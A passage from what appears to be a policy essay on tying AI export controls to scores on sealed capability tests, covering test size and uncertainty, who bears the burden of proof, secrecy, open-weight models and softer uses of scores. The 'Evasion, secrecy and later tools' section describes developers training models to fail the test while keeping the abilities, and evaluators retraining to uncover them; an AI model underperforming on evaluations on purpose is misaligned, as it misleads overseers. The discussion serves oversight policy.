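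Governments could avoid the statistics by defining the parameter as the score on those exact 60 tasks and requiring a licence for any model that solved at least 22. That rule would be clear, but the same model might need a licence under one year's edition of the test and not under the next.

### Who bears the doubt

A regime that takes uncertainty seriously has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. The choice matters a great deal in a short test:

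| Rule, with a limit of 35% | Licence needed from, in a 60-task test | Licence needed from, in a 370-task test |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter must show that the model is below the limit | 14 tasks solved (23%) | 112 tasks solved (30%) |
| Everyone ignores the uncertainty | 22 tasks solved (37%) | 130 tasks solved (35%) |
| The government must show that the model is above the limit | 29 tasks solved (48%) | 148 tasks solved (40%) |

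The model that solved 24 of 60 tasks needs a licence under either of the first two rules but not under the last. Wassenaar's machine tool entry does not account for measurement uncertainty, which works because the measurement error is small. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "adequate margins of safety" and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. That advice favours making the exporter prove that the model is below the limit.

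Their advice makes most sense when a developer is about to publish a model's weights or send them abroad, since a mistake would be permanent. If foreign customers will only use the model on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off access after a bad result, so ignoring the uncertainty does less harm.

The rule also affects who wants a better test. If inconclusive results count against the developer, it has a reason to pay for more tasks, because a longer test could clear its model. The developer benefits from a short, noisy test if those results count in its favor. Evaluators could keep costs down by starting with 60 tasks and adding more only for models that solve between 14 and 28.

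### What a published limit would add

Even an imperfect published threshold gives companies more to plan with than a private letter. In June 2026 Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with a letter that gave no threshold. With a published limit, a developer could test its model during training and, if the score was close, apply for a licence before announcing a release date. Its competitors could do the same, and customers abroad would have some warning that they might lose access. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the Chinese draft defines restrictions more clearly for companies expanding overseas.

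A score also measures ability more directly than a count of training operations. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that governments have come to treat computing power as if it were the danger itself. They note that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A threshold near 10²⁶ operations would not cover such systems, but a test of target recognition could.

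A model's capability is only part of the risk. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and a score could not have explained why officials imposed the June 2026 controls and then lifted them.

Someone also has to decide how much ability is too much. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers have taken over this decision from democratic institutions. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. A limit of 35% on a test is not tied to a level of harm in this way.

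A Wassenaar threshold would partly answer their objection, because governments would set it. But government technical experts would negotiate it in private, under pressure from affected companies. Parliaments and the public would have little more say than they have over the export control thresholds for lathes.

### Evasion, secrecy and later tools

Developers usually train models to score well, but an export limit would give them a reason to make models score badly. A company could train its model to fail at problems like those in the test while keeping the related abilities that customers pay for, much as Nvidia slowed the links on its chips. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that a state research academy used 12 requirements to test AI agents that find software flaws, and that a system from the security company 360 was the first in the country to pass. In the same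 month, according to 谢 and 黄, the draft catalogue listed AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the technologies that would need a licence. If officials used the academy's test to decide who needed a licence, companies that now want to pass might prefer to fail.

Keeping the tasks secret makes this kind of training harder. Evaluators can also train the model a little further to bring back hidden abilities. This cannot prove that a developer cheated, but it can show what a buyer could get out of the model. The control has achieved its purpose if a developer removes an ability so thoroughly that a little retraining cannot restore it.

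Keeping the test secret creates a problem between governments. If an American laboratory reported 34% for an American model and 36% for a French one, France would have to take the laboratory's word for it, and Russia would have to agree to a test it could not see.

The test's keeper could publish a cryptographic hash of the file before using it. A hash is a short string of characters that would change if even one task changed. A year later the keeper could publish the retired tasks, so that anyone could check them against the hash and mark the answers again. Each member state could also write a share of the tasks. This approach would work well for cryptography, where a computer can check whether an attack recovers the key, but badly for alloys and rockets, where the correct answers might be controlled technology that nobody could publish. It is most convincing for a small group of states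 that already test models together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

Scores can also rise after release as users find better tools and methods. If a larger token budget raised scores on a sealed test by 59%, the biggest gain in the UK institute's cyber study, a model that scored 25% at release could reach about 40% with no change to its weights. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using the largest practical token budget and by retesting at intervals, as builders do with machine tools close to the limit, but retesting would come too late for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. They could also lower the limit from 35% to 22% to allow for a 59% gain, but that would cover many models that never reach 35%.

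Open-weight models from abroad are the hardest problem. On 7 July 2026, less than four weeks after the letter to Anthropic, RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) described GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software flaws. The gap was wider in the UK institute's simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the leading American models. Finding a flaw may be easier than carrying out a long attack. Officials therefore have to judge foreign availability separately for each ability, because an overall ranking could lead them to overestimate or underestimate it.

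Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Governments could respond to this problem by letting the limit rise with the best open model. The sealed-test entry could cover only models that score above both 35% and the best freely downloadable model, so that exporters would not lose sales over abilities that anyone can get for free.

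That solution changes the purpose of the control. If a free model reached 60%, a closed model at 55% would need no licence, even though it was more dangerous than the models the control was originally meant to restrict. A moving limit suits governments that want to keep a lead over a rival, but those that mainly want to prevent harm need a fixed limit, like the MTCR's 300 kilometres. If free models pass that fixed limit, these governments will have to restrict something else, such as the equipment a weapons programme needs.

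### Live tests and narrow entries

Gupta and Reddie make the most detailed proposal for linking evaluations to export controls. They want evaluators to continually run a standing set of tests for dangerous tasks on new combinations of data, algorithms and hardware. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. A cyber test, for example, would measure how quickly a model finds a flaw in deliberately vulnerable code and how often its exploits work, with and without access to the source code.

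The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would design the tests. A secure section of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power, would host companies' models to prevent leaks. Companies would bear the burden of showing that their proposed exports did not materially increase risk.

In most cases, the Commerce Department would use the test score to decide where to set the limits for chips and software, not as the control parameter itself. If evaluators found that optimised algorithms could automate the discovery of software flaws on mid-range chips, the department would have to update its thresholds immediately. Exporters would still calculate a chip's processing score, so the parameter would remain easy to measure. Governments could also keep the test secret while making the rule public.

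However, if mid-range chips are enough, as in this example, shops and data centres around the world already own suitable hardware. A lower threshold would require licences for ordinary chips without recovering any already in circulation. The live test would therefore be more useful for detecting when a hardware limit has stopped working than for deciding where to move it. An immediate update is also possible only in national law, because a Wassenaar update takes about 21 months.

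Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers can optimise for a benchmark and that a central test site can become a bottleneck that favours companies with privileged access. They recommend evaluators independent of the companies and a way to contest the results. Their examples cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and military functions such as target recognition. They do not propose tests for alloys, rocket design or codebreaking, so someone would have to write those first.

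SIPRI suggests a narrower approach of adding new list entries for specific sensitive AI systems, such as facial recognition. NIST already tests facial recognition in a way that could support a threshold. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have not seen. NIST reports how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person when it is set to wrongly match, for example, only one in a million pairs of pictures of different people.

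An entry could cover software that misses fewer than 1% of true matches at that setting. Measuring a rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 pairs of photographs, which a government that issues passports can easily obtain. Testing alloy design on 38,000 independent tasks is not feasible if each task needs a laboratory.

Materials science has some narrow systems that would suit this approach. An entry might cover software specially designed to predict the stress-rupture life of nickel alloys, if its predictions for unpublished samples were accurate enough. Laboratories already have unpublished measurements to test it against, and its score would be easy to interpret because the software does only one thing. But a general-purpose model that made equally good predictions would fall outside the entry, because nobody designed it specially for alloys. Removing the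 words "specially designed" would bring that model in, but the control would then also restrict its unrelated uses.

### Softer uses of a score

A government could use a score to choose which models experts examine more closely, much as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds, rather than let the score alone determine whether an exporter needs a licence. If the trigger were set low, at 14 of the 60 tasks, a model with a true success rate of exactly 35% would escape review only about 2% of the time. About three in ten models with a true rate of 20% would be reviewed unnecessarily, but their exporters would lose some weeks rather than a foreign market.

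Reviewers could also consider what a score leaves out, such as a model's safeguards, the intended customers and whether a free model can do the same. But developers would lose much of the certainty a published limit offers, because they would know what triggers a review but not how it would end. Letting developers go ahead if they hear nothing by a set deadline would reduce this uncertainty.

A score could also be used as a licence condition, but only after something else, such as a catch-all control or a count of training operations, has triggered the licence requirement. The licence could allow foreign customers to use the model on the developer's own computers as long as its score on the sealed test stayed below 50%, and require a new test after each major update. It could limit a higher-scoring model to approved users, as the second June letter did with Mythos 5. The government and the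 developer could settle the details of the test in private, without asking 42 states to agree on them.

SIPRI also suggests wider military end-use controls for certain high-risk destinations and users. A government could combine these controls with an evaluation score, so that a high score mattered only for exports to those customers. A Canadian law firm, for example, would then not need a licence just because a model is good at hacking.

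Confidential early warning requires the least precision, because a statistical error wouldn't cost anyone a sale. A developer would tell its government when a model passed an agreed score or made a serious discovery, and the government would decide whom else to tell. China's interim registration requirement is a compulsory version, since companies must tell the ministry what they plan to export, to whom and for what purpose. However, it depends on what they intend to transfer rather than on test results.

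The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 are the best example so far. Because the companies told the American government first, network operators could start replacing ciphers before anyone published an attack. A warning to all the Wassenaar states would have reached Russia, so a system like this will probably stay within small groups of allies. Outsiders cannot check whether such warnings are accurate, or whether officials keep a discovery for their own intelligence agencies.

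Early warning is less useful when there is no flaw to patch, as would be the case if a model worked out how to heat-treat a controlled alloy. Governments could still review the licences they grant for powders, furnaces and test equipment, which a buyer would need even with perfect instructions.
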